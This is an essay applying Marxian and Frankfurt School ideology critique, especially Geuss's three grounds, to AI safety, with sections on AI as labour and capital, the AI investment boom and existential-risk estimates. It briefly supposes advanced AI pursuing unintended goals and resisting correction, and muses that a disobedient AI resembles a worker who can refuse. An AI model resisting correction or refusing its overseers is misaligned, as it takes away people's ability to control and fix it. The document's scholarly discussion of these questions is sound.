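# Ideology critique of AI safety in the Marxian and Frankfurt School tradition

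## AI safety and three ways to call a belief ideological

Ideology critique is a kind of social criticism that examines why people believe what they do about their own society and whom those beliefs help. It goes back to Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels in the 1840s, and in the twentieth century the philosophers of the Frankfurt School, including Theodor Adorno and Jürgen Habermas, made it central to their work. AI safety is much newer and comprises the research, organisations and policies that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In recent years, writers on the left have used ideology critique to argue that AI safety, above all the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, serves capital or a small technological elite.

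The best-known version of the charge concerns extinction. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics answered that talk of extinction serves the companies building AI. They argued that it makes the companies' products sound powerful, that it may worry legislators into writing rules only large firms can afford to follow, and that it draws attention away from wages.

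A critic who calls the belief that AI is dangerous "ideological" might mean any of three things. She might mean that the belief is wrong, a sales pitch or a confusion presented as a forecast. She might mean that it entrenches the AI companies' power, whether or not it is true. Or she might mean that people hold it for bad reasons, such as because a company pays them or because they like to think of themselves as saving the world. Proving one of these claims does not prove the others, so evidence that the companies profit from the fear of AI does not show that AI is safe.

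Raymond Geuss, a philosopher at Cambridge, distinguished these meanings in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), in a chapter that Eagleton (1994) reprinted in his reader *Ideology*. In his terms, epistemic criticism addresses a belief's claim to knowledge, functional criticism addresses what the belief does in society, and genetic criticism addresses how people came to hold it. Geuss was writing about Habermas, but his division fits the dispute over AI safety well, because much of that dispute depends on what people mean by "serves".

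### What there is to criticise

"AI safety" is a loose name, and a critic can aim at quite different parts of it.

AI safety consists of beliefs, practices and institutions. Here, "the AI risk belief" means the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. People who hold it argue, roughly, that a system more capable than people might pursue goals its designers never intended and resist correction, or that somebody might use such a system to build a weapon. In practice, alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and evaluators test what a system can do and how it behaves, such as whether it will help a novice make a pathogen. The institutions include AI companies with safety teams, philanthropic funders, and outside organisations such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can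 do, and the British government's AI Security Institute.

A critique of the belief in AI risk, the safety research, or the institutions may not apply to the others. If the belief is false and no AI system will ever threaten humanity, a test that catches a system writing working malware is still useful. If the belief is true but two or three donors have far too much say over who gets to study the problem, the institutions deserve criticism but the belief does not.

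Geuss gives the example of peasants in the Abruzzi in 1600 and English Catholics in Toronto in 1950, who took part in the same rite of baptism but cannot be expected to have had the same beliefs about it. People can likewise run the same safety evaluation for different reasons. One engineer may run it because she fears extinction, and her colleague because a customer might sue. A critic who debunks the fear of extinction has not yet addressed the colleague's reason or the evaluation itself.

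Geuss also separates what a set of beliefs is about from what it influences. Beliefs about the nature of the gods may in practice regulate trade and politics. Similarly, a belief about machines that do not exist yet may influence a vote on regulation or an investor's decision today. The critics of AI safety are mostly interested in this kind of influence, and they are right that nobody can infer it from the content of the belief, so it has to be investigated.

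### Ideology from Marx to the Frankfurt School

In Eagleton's account, the French aristocrat Antoine Destutt de Tracy coined the word "ideology" in a prison cell during the Terror, as the name of a science of ideas that would free people from superstition. Napoleon, who disliked independent intellectuals, turned the word into a term of abuse.

Marx inherited the word "ideology" and some of the contempt attached to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), he took notes on Destutt de Tracy in 1844 and returned to him when preparing *Capital*. In the manuscripts known as *The German Ideology*, he and Engels attacked a group of German philosophers for supposing that ideas drive history. They attributed the mistake to the philosophers' place in the division of labour. Once a society produces enough to spare some people from material work, those people can make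 a living from law, religion, politics or philosophy, and they naturally imagine that their own work directs everyone else's. A present-day Marxist might say something similar about people whose job is to think about intelligence and who conclude that intelligence will decide the future of the species.

Scholars disagree about how pejorative Marx's use of "ideology" was. Márkus finds that the word always has a negative, unmasking sense in *The German Ideology*. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* treats the concept itself as descriptive and attributes the scorn to Marx's finding the ideologists ridiculous. Neither Marx nor Engels wrote a theory of ideology, so later Marxists built theories from their scattered remarks. An especially influential remark was that in every epoch the thoughts of the dominant class are the dominant thoughts. It led to the "dominant ideology thesis", according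 to which a ruling class formulates beliefs that suit its rule, and the classes beneath it put up with being ruled because they largely adopt those beliefs.

The term "false consciousness" comes from a letter Engels wrote to the historian Franz Mehring in 1893. Engels said that the ideologist thinks consciously but with a false consciousness, because he does not know the real motives that drive him. The ideologist is therefore wrong about why he holds his beliefs. He thinks he reached them by argument, but his material circumstances led him to them. His conclusions may also be false, but the letter's definition does not require it.

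The meaning of "false consciousness" later changed. Lenin wrote that workers could choose only between bourgeois and socialist ideology, and his followers came to call any departure from the correct line false consciousness. Georg Lukács, the Hungarian philosopher whose *History and Class Consciousness* (1923) shaped the Frankfurt School, equated the long-term interests of the working class with those of humanity, which tied false consciousness to any view that fell short of those interests. Today, people often use the phrase to mean that the oppressed hold false beliefs that keep them oppressed.

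Not everyone on the left accepts that story. *Ideology and Self-Emancipation* (Roberts, 2024) lists a series of attacks on it, from Abercrombie, Hill and Turner's 1980 book to Vivek Chibber's 2022 book. According to Eagleton's *Ideology: An Introduction* (1991), the 1980 book argued that dominant ideologies may unite the people at the top but do much less to win over those below, who go along mostly because they need the wages. Eagleton thought the book overcorrected. Still, its argument suggests that if the belief in AI risk serves the companies politically, it may hardly need to reach the public, and persuading a few hundred officials, investors and engineers might be enough.

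The Frankfurt School added that a theory of society should help to free people as well as describe them. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes Geuss's definition of a critical theory as one that gives people "a kind of knowledge inherently productive of enlightenment and emancipation". Such a theory makes people aware of coercion they had not noticed, often partly self-imposed, and so lets them work out their true interests. The standard example is *Capital*, in which Marx tries to show workers how a free contract with an employer can still be exploitation.

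Two demands follow for critics of AI safety. The first is that ideology critique must be a form of knowledge. On Geuss's account, critics in this tradition fault a belief for being a delusion, not for being nasty or immoral. Their criticism must therefore be capable of being true or false, and Geuss asks under what conditions anyone would count it as refuted. A critic who would keep saying that AI safety serves capital no matter what the companies did has not met this demand.

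The other demand is that the critic apply the critique to herself. Ng (2015), following Geuss, describes ideology critique as part of the society it criticises. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, ask how a critic can know that ideology hasn't distorted her own view if it distorts what everyone in her society believes. A sociologist who thinks AI safety is a racket may compete with its researchers for grants and press coverage. She may still be right, but she can't treat their interests as a refutation of what they say unless she is willing to have her own interests treated the same way.

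### Geuss's division

Geuss begins by noting that people use the word "ideology" to answer different questions. An anthropologist who studies a group may call all of its beliefs, attitudes, habits and rituals its ideology. Every human group, including AI safety researchers, has an ideology in this descriptive sense, and saying so neither praises nor blames the group.

"Ideology" also has narrower descriptive senses. It can mean a world-view, a set of beliefs that are widely shared in a group, fit together, guide much of what its members do, concern large matters such as death or work, and are hard to give up. The AI risk belief plausibly belongs to a world-view for some of its holders, though for an engineer who joined the field for an interesting job it may be one opinion among many. "Ideology" can also mean a programme of action based on an explicit theory of how society works. The American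 sociologist Daniel Bell added two conditions, that the programme aims to transform society as a whole and that its supporters hold it with more passion than (as Geuss reads him) the evidence allows. Geuss points out that the first condition makes it very easy for liberals like Bell to say that they have no ideology.

In the positive sense, an ideology is something desirable. Lenin spoke warmly of "socialist ideology", and Eagleton explains that he meant beliefs that unite a class and inspire it to pursue interests Lenin approved of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes that this is a separate sense. It argues against Geuss that, once there are many ideologies, anyone who praises one is using the word descriptively and adding a judgement made on other grounds. That seems right, and little in the argument over AI safety depends on whether the positive sense is separate.

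The critics need the pejorative sense of ideology, in which an ideology is a set of beliefs or attitudes that people would be better off without because it is defective in what it claims, what it does or where it comes from. Geuss cautions that in most of the interesting cases the delusion is not an ordinary factual error, even a sophisticated one. Eagleton agrees that nobody would call a belief ideological merely for being mistaken, however badly. If AI forecasters have only extrapolated a trend wrongly, they need better data, and ideology critique is unnecessary.

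In **epistemic criticism**, the critic asks whether the evidence supports the belief and whether its holders mistake what kind of belief it is. Geuss lists several such mistakes, the best known of which is taking a social arrangement for a fact of nature. A critic of this kind might say that people who talk about "the arrival of superintelligence" make a series of corporate decisions sound like a natural event.

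**Functional criticism** calls a belief ideological because it supports, stabilises or legitimises unjust institutions or practices. Geuss analyses this kind of criticism more carefully than most people who cite him, and several of his distinctions apply directly to AI.

A belief can support a social order without justifying it. Geuss's example is the belief that the ruling class is strong and ruthless and that resistance is hopeless. If enough people believe this, the rulers are safer, but nobody could offer it as a reason why they ought to rule. Similarly, the belief that AI is coming whatever anyone does may discourage opposition to the companies without giving anyone a reason to think they deserve their position. The claim that only a careful company should build something so dangerous is at least an attempted justification. A critic should say whether she means that a belief supports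 the order or that it offers a justification for it. She should also say whether the belief merely helps to keep the order going or is enough to keep it going, since Geuss notes that "stabilise" can mean either.

Geuss also asks which power is objectionable. Ideology might be whatever supports the power to frustrate people's preferences, but any workable society frustrates some. It might be whatever supports power that claims to be legitimate, but the claim may be valid. It might be whatever supports unequal power, but Marxists themselves hold that unequal power is unavoidable at some stages of history. He ends with power beyond what a society needs to maintain itself, and even there he asks why the surplus should always count as illegitimate.

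Suppose a critic proves that fear of AI has helped to concentrate the industry in three companies. A defender can reply that three companies are easier to inspect than three hundred, and that some concentration is acceptable when a technology is dangerous, as it is with enriched uranium. The reply may be mistaken, but until the critic answers it, she has described an effect without showing why it is bad. *Ideal Speech*, a review in the London Review of Books, reads Geuss as showing that functional criticism depends on the other two kinds, because without some account of people's legitimate interests it has no grounds for condemning anything.

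Geuss describes two further versions of functional criticism. In the first, an ideology masks the contradictions in a society, which it can do without containing any false beliefs, just by drawing attention elsewhere. The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from surveillance and low pay is of this type, and it could be right even if the risk of extinction is real. In the second, favoured by those who read Marx as a theorist of technical progress, an ideology is whatever obstructs the development of the productive forces. By that standard, AI safety might be ideological because it slows AI down. Functional critics can therefore call AI safety an ideology either because it helps the AI industry or because it hinders it.

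**Genetic criticism** concerns the origins of a belief: its history, the social position of the people who hold it, or their motives for adopting it. Engels's letter is an example, as is the work of Karl Mannheim, the sociologist who treated ideologies as expressions of the experience of a class. The obvious objection is that it commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by how someone came to hold it. Geuss says an unsavoury history is a reason to examine a belief more carefully than usual, but not in itself a good reason to reject it. He sees a possible exception for beliefs whose holders would find they had no reason left to hold them once they admitted their real motives, but he is not sure any such beliefs exist.

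### Where summaries go further than Geuss

Critics often encounter this division in summaries, which tend to overstate its strength. Buchanan and Levinson give a good recent summary, but it departs from Geuss in ways that would change what a critic of AI safety has to prove.

On functional criticism, they write that according to functionalist views ideologies "exist because" they support unjust orders. Geuss's definition is weaker. It counts a belief as ideological because of the role it plays, whether or not that role explains why the belief exists. The stronger version is a functional explanation, and it needs far more evidence. The fear of AI may well help Anthropic or OpenAI raise money, but that would not show that the fear exists for this reason.

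Buchanan and Levinson write of genetic criticism that once people understand how an ideology arose and spread, they will have "conclusive reasons" to reject it. Geuss allows this at most in a special case, and only tentatively. Buchanan and Levinson also say that all three approaches take ideologies to misrepresent social reality. That fits most of the tradition, but not Geuss's distracting belief, which can mask a contradiction and still be entirely true.

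Buchanan and Levinson also define the epistemic ground differently from Geuss. For Geuss, a belief is epistemically defective when evidence doesn't support it or when people mistake it for another kind of belief. Buchanan and Levinson place the defect in the processes by which people form, spread and accept beliefs. Their definition therefore counts as epistemic much of what Geuss would call genetic, which makes it tempting to treat a belief's suspicious origin as a flaw in the argument for it.

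The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead sorts criticisms by what an ideology undermines: its holders' own interests, justice, or knowledge. A belief that people could keep only while ignorant of its causes then counts as another failure of knowledge. Geuss's classification is more useful for AI safety because so many of the complaints are about where the belief came from (its funders, its science fiction, its Californian subcultures), and these should be kept separate from complaints about whether the belief is true.

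### Why the charges come apart, and why critics run them together

A locksmith who warns about burglars stands to gain from the warning, and he may have entered the trade because he enjoys frightening people. Neither affects how many burglars there are. A belief can be true even if it brings money or power to people who should not have it, or if people came to it for poor reasons.

A belief can also be false without having a suspect origin. A careful forecaster with no stake in the matter can extrapolate from good data and still be wrong because the trend breaks. A false belief that does have a suspect origin may still do nothing for anybody in power, which is probably true of most conspiracy theories about secret lizard rulers. Knowing whether a belief is ideological on one of Geuss's grounds therefore does not tell us whether it is ideological on the other two.

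Critics often slide from one of these three senses of "ideological" to another, partly because the source texts are ambiguous. When Marx and Engels called the ruling ideas the ideas of the ruling class, Eagleton observes, they probably meant that the ruling class produces them. But the words could also mean that the ruling class merely possesses them, wherever they came from. The English middle class, for example, used the mystique of monarchy but did not invent it. In *The Real World of Ideology*, McCarney (1980) insists on a similar distinction between the thesis that ideology serves class interests and the thesis that class interests determine it, and he denies that Marx built the second into his definition of ideology. Applied to AI, the distinction is between a company that invented the fear of extinction and one that made use of a fear that already existed.

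The tradition also encourages the slide from one ground to another. Geuss thinks that the interesting theories of ideology connect two or more of the grounds, and the Frankfurt School thought its own theory superior because it did so. A theorist might argue, for instance, that people who see society only from the top will get some things wrong about it, which links the origin of a belief to its falsehood. Making such a link is legitimate, but it needs its own argument. A short polemic usually omits that argument. It offers functional evidence (the chief executives signed the statement, and they stand to gain), then makes a genetic claim (that is why they say it), and leaves the reader with the impression that there is nothing to worry about.

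In *The Insidious Ambiguity of "Ideology"*, McGrath describes three traditions that use the word differently: for rationalisations that serve an interest, for pseudoscientific zealotry, and for political outlooks in general. He argues that ordinary speech has blended these meanings until everybody seems to be an ideologue. A reader who hears that AI safety is "an ideology" may therefore take this to mean that it serves financial interests, that it is fanatical, or only that it is a political outlook.

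Here is the opening charge again, that talk of AI extinction serves the companies building AI, spelled out on each ground.

| Ground | What the critic claims | What would prove it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | The belief is unfounded, or its holders mistake corporate choices for a process that nobody controls. | Faults in the evidence and arguments for the belief itself. | People should correct or drop the belief, whoever gains from it. |
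| Functional | The belief, true or false, strengthens companies whose power is unjust. | Laws, money or attention that moved in the companies' favour because people held the belief, and an argument that the resulting power is unjust. | People should change who acts on the belief, and how. Whether AI is dangerous stays open. |
| Genetic | People hold the belief because of company money, career or wishful thinking, and not for the reasons they give. | A history of how they came to hold it, in which their stated reasons did little of the work. | The belief needs a harder look. It has to go only if its holders would have no reason left to keep it. |

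The functional charge is probably the one that most critics care about, but a person who is sure that advanced AI could kill everyone can accept it in full. She might even find it more alarming than the critic does, because in her view it means that the companies creating the danger also control the response to it. She would then want testing moved out of the laboratories and funding to come from people who own no shares in them.

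## Marxist accounts of AI as labour and capital

A critic who says that the fear of AI serves capital needs to explain what the owners of capital want from AI. Some Marxists expect AI to make labour cheap or unnecessary, while others see a speculative boom that will end in a crash. Nearly all of them use concepts that Marx developed to analyse the steam-powered factory.

### Marx's terms

In Marx's account, workers sell their **labour power**, or capacity to work, for an agreed time, rather than their labour itself. Marx writes in *Capital Volume One* that the buyer consumes labour power by setting the seller to work. The wage covers the cost of keeping a worker fit to return the next day, but the value she adds to the product in a day can exceed that cost. Marx calls the excess **surplus value** and thinks all profit comes from it.

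In *The Gamble*, an undated essay on the website of the anti-capitalist group Plan C, Krist WM gives the example of a baker who works ten hours a day. In the first five he bakes enough bread to cover his wage, and in the other five he produces surplus value for the owner. The owner can get more surplus value by making him work longer. Marx also describes a way to get more without lengthening the day. If machines make food and clothing so cheap that four hours of baking cover the wage, six hours remain for the owner.

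Marx calls the money a firm spends on labour power **variable capital**, because in his view workers produce more value than they are paid. He calls the money it spends on machines, buildings and materials **constant capital**, because he thinks these only pass their existing value on to the product. This distinction rests on the labour theory of value, which holds that a commodity's value is the labour time society needs to make it, so only labour adds new value. Most economists and some Marxists reject the theory, so it matters which arguments about AI depend on it.

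Marx argues that the rate of profit tends to fall. He defines this rate as surplus value divided by the capital advanced, or s/(c + v). If, for example, firms spend 50 on machines and materials (c) and 50 on wages (v), and their workers produce a surplus (s) of 50, the rate of profit is 50 per cent. If competition then drives the firms to spend 150 on machines and materials while wages and surplus stay the same, the rate drops to 25 per cent. The ratio of c to v, which Marxists call the organic composition of capital, rises from one to three.

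Marx knew that other factors push the rate of profit back up. For example, machines get cheaper, and cheaper consumer goods raise the surplus. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if real wages stay constant and firms adopt only techniques that lower their costs, the general rate of profit cannot fall. Some Marxists reject how he values inputs and outputs in his proof, and the dispute continues.

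Marx gave another account of machinery in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58. Readers have called the passage the "Fragment on Machines" since the early 1960s, according to *General Intellect*, an article in the journal Krisis. In it, Marx writes that the growth of fixed capital, meaning equipment that lasts through many rounds of production, shows how far "general social knowledge has become a direct force of production". He uses the English term **general intellect** for this knowledge. He expects production for exchange to break down once wealth depends more on science than on hours worked.

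People now apply this to AI because a language model trained on much of what humanity has written looks a lot like a general intellect with a corporate owner. John Bellamy Foster, the editor of the American socialist magazine Monthly Review, reads the Fragment this way in *The Fetishism of AI*, which Janata Weekly reprinted. He argues that firms that take over society's knowledge to enrich a few owners will bring repeated crises on themselves.

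Scholars of Marx are more cautious about the Fragment. Pasquinelli (2019) reads the phrase "general intellect" as an echo of the March of Intellect, a British campaign for mass education. The London Magazine endorsed the campaign in 1828 for the benefit of "the general intellect of the country", meaning the minds of the public. Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, finds that the passage is mainly about fixed capital and treats labour and value too narrowly. Heinrich, in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, calls it a misconception that Marx overcame in *Capital*, where the same growth of machinery raises surplus value instead of bringing down capitalism. Readings of the Fragment as Marx's prophecy about AI therefore rely on a draft whose conclusion he probably gave up.

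### Whether a machine can do what a worker does

In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), the most influential Marxist history of AI, Matteo Pasquinelli argues that engineers automate work by copying an existing division of labour. Others had already divided the work of making mathematical tables into simple additions when Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine, an early calculating machine, to do them. Pasquinelli sees AI as a late stage of the same process, in which software extracts patterns from what people do and say. *Book Review—The Eye of the Master* (Alex M and Duncan B, 2026) quotes his conclusion that AI moves workers into a new social order and does not simply replace them. The people who label data for AI systems are an example. Foster reports that in 2022 OpenAI relied on Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour for sorting violent and sexual text.

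A machine built from human work can still exceed it. Babbage's design copied the work of clerks and would have out-calculated them. Pasquinelli also claims that "the public mythology of artificial intelligence has always operated on the side of capital". The history of calculating machines cannot support a claim that broad. He would need to show what the mythology did in each period, and because he says "always", it is hard to imagine what he would count as a counterexample.

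In *Why Machines Cannot Create Value* (1997), the American philosopher George Caffentzis asked what follows if computers can in principle perform any task that people perform. Marxists could then no longer say that labour creates value because it requires some skill that machines lack. Caffentzis argued that the difference is that workers can refuse to work, whereas machines can only break down. Workers can strike, slow down or walk out, and employers have to organise production around that possibility. He also argued that highly automated industries draw their profits from surplus value produced elsewhere, so more automation in one place requires more low-paid labour in another.

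In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue that the AI of their day is still machinery in Marx's sense, though it may become what he called a general condition of production, like roads or electricity, which every firm has to use to compete. They think AGI would be different, because Marx had specialised machines in mind when he excluded machines from value creation. Labour power is distinctive because the same person can learn to weave, keep accounts or drive a cart. A system with that flexibility might count as labour power if firms employed it under the right social conditions, and capital could then go on growing without human workers.

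The disagreement depends on whether labour is special because it is flexible or because it can refuse. If it is special because it can refuse, the disobedient AI that safety researchers worry about would come closer to being a worker than the obedient one they are trying to build.

Aaron Benanav, an economic historian, doubts that automation is the main reason for the shortage of good jobs. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020) he blames slow growth, which he traces to worldwide overcapacity in manufacturing since the 1970s. If machines had been replacing workers unusually quickly, output per worker should have been rising unusually fast, but its growth had slowed. He expects more people to end up in insecure, poorly paid jobs than in permanent unemployment. His figures predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show what later systems will do, but his test still applies to claims that AI is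 now ending work.

Earlier forecasts also give reason for caution. Deranty and Corbin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, review a 2017 study by Frey and Osborne that estimated 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk within two decades, and a 2018 study of 32 countries that found 14 per cent of jobs highly automatable. Even accurate forecasts would not show who benefits. In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit* (2021), the philosopher Katharina Nieswandt points out that earlier leaps in productivity did not bring a life of leisure. Whether the next one does depends partly on what people think someone must do to merit an income.

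### Why firms race towards a danger

Competition can push a firm to adopt a technology whatever its owner thinks of the consequences. Marx called the additional profit that the first adopter earns while it produces more cheaply than its rivals extra surplus value (*Extra-Mehrwert*).

In an invented example, a product sells for 12, every firm makes it for 10, and each earns 2 per unit. One firm finds a way to make it for 8. It could keep charging 12 and earn 4, but it cuts the price to 11 to win customers and earns 3. Its rivals have to match the price, so they earn only 1 until they adopt the new method, which they do as soon as they can. If competition then brings profits back to 2 per unit, the price settles at 10.

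| Stage | Price | Innovator's cost | Innovator's profit | Rivals' cost | Rivals' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the innovation | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| One firm has the new method | 11 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Every firm has it | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Once the price reaches 10, a firm still using the old method earns nothing, so no firm can afford to return to it. The innovator has lost its advantage, and the next invention will start the process again.

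Suppose the new method carries a small chance of a disaster that would hit everyone, including people who never used it. An owner who abstains gives up her profit but removes only her own contribution to the risk. She can sincerely believe in the danger and still adopt the method. She can also ask the government to restrict it, because a rule that also binds her rivals would cost her much less than abstaining alone.

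Krist WM uses Marx's concept to explain why the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction kept building AI. The essay mentions the suspicion that they exaggerate AI's power to raise their companies' value, but its explanation does not depend on their lying. The explanation also covers their calls for regulation, since states often restrain individual firms to protect the system in which all of them make money. If this is right, continuing to build AI does not prove that the executives disbelieve their own warnings, contrary to a popular argument.

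The bakery is an imperfect model of the AI industry. An owner who buys a dough mixer to keep up with the shop next door resembles a law firm or a bank that adopts AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the makers of dough mixers. They are racing for a market, but investors have covered their losses for years, so their leaders probably have more freedom to slow down than a bakery owner close to bankruptcy. The difference also matters for the claim that AI safety serves capital, because a rule that slowed the release of new models might protect the companies that already sell them while hurting employers who hoped to buy cheaper ones.

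The AI race also has causes other than capitalism. Deranty and Corbin name national rivalry alongside profit as a force behind AI, and Krist WM describes the industrial campaigns of Stalin and Mao as attempts by "red" elites to compete in a global technological race. Abolishing private ownership would not by itself stop governments from racing each other.

### The promise of AGI and the investment boom

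AGI appeals to employers because it promises production without workers. Foster reports that in February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Alex M and Duncan B compare such promises with those of Andrew Ure, an early nineteenth-century business writer who welcomed the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, because it would restore order among the workers. Employers can benefit from such promises before they come true, since people who expect a machine to replace them may ask for lower wages, though Suleyman's forecast is not evidence that they do.

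Other Marxists think the promise matters mainly to investors. Jacobin's *Nobody Asked for AI* (2026) attributes the boom to the investment decisions of concentrated capital, with little consumer demand behind it, and puts Big Tech's capital spending since the boom began at $1 trillion. Foster reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent $150 billion in 2022 and $360 billion in 2025, and planned in early 2026 to spend $650 billion that year. He also reports that five technology companies invested $561 billion in AI between 2023 and 2025 and took in $35 billion from those investments, before costs.

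That comparison is a little unfair, because a half-built railway would have looked just as hopeless. But New Left Review's *After AI* explains why AI investors cannot wait as long as railway investors did. Almost three-quarters of the investment in a data centre goes on computing equipment, mostly chips, which may be nearly worthless after five years. The loans typically run for five to seven years, and the borrowers expect to refinance the whole sum at the end. The article also cites JP Morgan's estimate that AI providers would need about $650 billion of revenue a year indefinitely, equivalent to around $35 a month from every iPhone user, to earn a 10 per cent return on the expected investment.

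Several Marxists also ask why investors had so much money to place. Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, calls the AI boom a response to crisis. He argues that profits in older industries have declined, so capital moves into what Marx called fictitious capital, meaning shares, bonds and other claims on future surplus value. He expects AI to make the underlying problem worse because it is so capital-intensive. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost about $5 million, training GPT-4 reportedly cost about $100 million, and projections for later models range from $500 million to $1 billion.

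Timcke says that these figures are consistent with a rising organic composition of capital but do not prove it. Some of his other figures fit his argument less well. He calls labour a small part of the cost, but he also reports that a competitive research team costs nearly $1 billion a year, as much as his highest projection for a training run. Data centres cost far more than either, which helps his case. He also writes that serving one more user costs almost nothing and that OpenAI loses money on each request, but both can be true only if OpenAI charges next to nothing.

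His revenue figures also support a less pessimistic conclusion than the one he draws. In one part of the article he gives Anthropic's valuation as $61 billion on revenue of $5 billion a year, about 12 times revenue. Elsewhere he gives it as about $965 billion on $47 billion in mid-2026, or roughly 20 times. The company therefore found many more paying customers, although investors' expectations grew even faster. These figures don't show that it makes a profit, and a crash remains possible, but the statement that AI companies cannot find paying customers is out of date.

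In *Beyond techno-feudalism*, Goodell Ugalde (2026), a doctoral student at Queen's University in Canada, builds on the work of the American Marxists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy. They argued in *Monopoly Capital* (1966) that large corporations produce more surplus than they can profitably reinvest, and that the economy stagnates unless something absorbs it. Goodell Ugalde argues that AI absorbs this surplus through an expanded sales effort, investment that no proven need in production justifies, and the growth of one narrow sector far beyond the rest. He expects the AI bubble to end in write-downs, mergers and greater power for the surviving owners.

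His opponents include Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, who thinks that technology platforms have already replaced capitalism with something closer to feudalism. In Jacobin's *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* (2026), Varoufakis defends this as a Marxist position and attributes the change to a mutation of capital itself. *It's Not Neofeudalism, It's Hypercapitalism* (2026), published in Jacobin three months earlier, argues that firms like Google build and run infrastructure that other businesses use, and do not merely live off those businesses. The dispute matters less to the critique of AI safety than it seems to, because on either view a handful of companies have gained enormous power.

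### If AI replaces most labour

The promise of production without workers is in tension with the charge that AI investment is a bubble. If AI replaces a great deal of labour, employers will pay for it out of the wages they save, and the investment may prove sound.

AI providers could earn the revenue they need by replacing a small share of the world's paid work. By JP Morgan's estimate, the $650 billion they need each year is 0.55 per cent of world output. If wages are about half of world output, that is little more than 1 per cent of the world's wage bill. Employers would want to keep some of the savings, so AI would have to replace a larger share of wages than this, but still far less than all of them. A critic who says both that AI will throw millions out of their jobs and that its revenues can never justify the spending needs to explain how both can be true. She might say that competition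 will pass most of the gains to the firms that use AI, or that the crash will come before the job losses.

Much of this analysis does not depend on the labour theory of value. The example of extra surplus value used only prices and costs. Pasquinelli's thesis is about the history of technology, and Benanav's is about growth and productivity. Baran and Sweezy's surplus is roughly what a society produces minus what it costs to produce, which an economist of any school could try to estimate. Timcke's warning that revenue may not cover spending on chips relies on ordinary accounting. But his claim that AI tends to lower the rate of profit because it uses so little labour does depend on the theory, as does Caffentzis's claim that machines create no value.

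If only labour creates value, an economy that used hardly any labour would produce hardly any surplus value, and capitalism would run out of profit. Vladimir Dmitriev, a Russian economist, saw the difficulty with this in 1898. If 100 units of goods and machines became 110 after a year in a fully automated economy, the owners would earn a return of 10 per cent with nobody working. A Marxist can reply that value is a relation between people who work and trade with each other, so Dmitriev's economy is no longer capitalist. Even if that is right, the owners would still have all 10 extra units.

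An economy without human workers would not necessarily collapse for lack of customers, even though people without wages buy very little. Owners could buy from one another, firms could buy machines to make more machines, and governments could tax the owners and hand out the money. *Inhuman Power* takes seriously the possibility of growth without human workers or customers, and it fits a world with AGI better than any other Marxist account. It is also the bleakest account for the labour movement, which has always depended on employers needing workers and losing money when they strike.

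## Epistemic critique and the errors AI safety is said to make

The owners of AI companies may want machines that replace workers, but that does not show people who fear such machines are mistaken. A critic who thinks these people are mistaken has to say what they get wrong, either about AI or about the society that builds it. In the chapter that Eagleton reprinted, Geuss lists four errors that can make a set of beliefs ideological, and none of them is simply a failed prediction.

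One error is to mistake what kind of belief one holds. Geuss's example is the early positivists' view of theology. They thought that only statements open to observation could be knowledge, so they objected to people who claimed to know things about gods, but not to religious belief that made no such claim. Someone who rejects positivism can still object to presenting a value judgement as a statement of fact. More data will not correct this error, because the judgement itself may be sound.

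Another error is to mistake a human activity for a natural process outside anyone's control, which Geuss calls an "objectification" mistake. People who make this error may still predict events correctly. For example, the residents of a mill town may be right that the mill will close but wrong to think that the closure, like the weather, is outside anyone's control.

People can also mistake one group's interest for everyone's. This error comes closest to an ordinary false belief, but correcting it gives everyone outside the group a reason to stop cooperating.

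Finally, people can fail to notice that they help make a belief true by acting on it. Buchanan and Levinson describe how people who believe women are inferior treat them accordingly, and the results then seem to confirm the belief. Geuss objects when people use a self-fulfilling belief to justify their actions and overlook their own part in making it true. He sees nothing wrong with holding such a belief knowingly.

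### Putting a number on catastrophe

Writers on AI risk often estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that such numbers seem objective and turn authors into "experts" who can apparently calculate the future. They base this on a review of 81 peer-reviewed articles about existential risk from AI, which they examined for unstated assumptions.

On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 items. They removed 45 duplicates, 78 items after screening, and 29 during the full reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each remaining article, using a shared coding sheet. They looked at how each article defined AI and linked it to existential risk, how it handled time and probability, and which economic, political and material conditions it considered.

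Many writers treated people and machines as competitors and cited games or benchmark scores to show that the machines were catching up. A sizable share linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics on which any future AI depends, and writers generally described AI as an agent that develops by itself. There were exceptions, such as Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and declining research productivity make runaway growth unlikely.

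Calculations were very common. One author concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and two others estimated that a certain kind of AI system could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think that such a claim implies that people should adopt the measure that reduces the risk. Geuss's first error is easy to make here, because the likelihood of a catastrophe is a question of fact, but how much people should give up to avoid it depends partly on values, including how much the lives of people not yet born should count.

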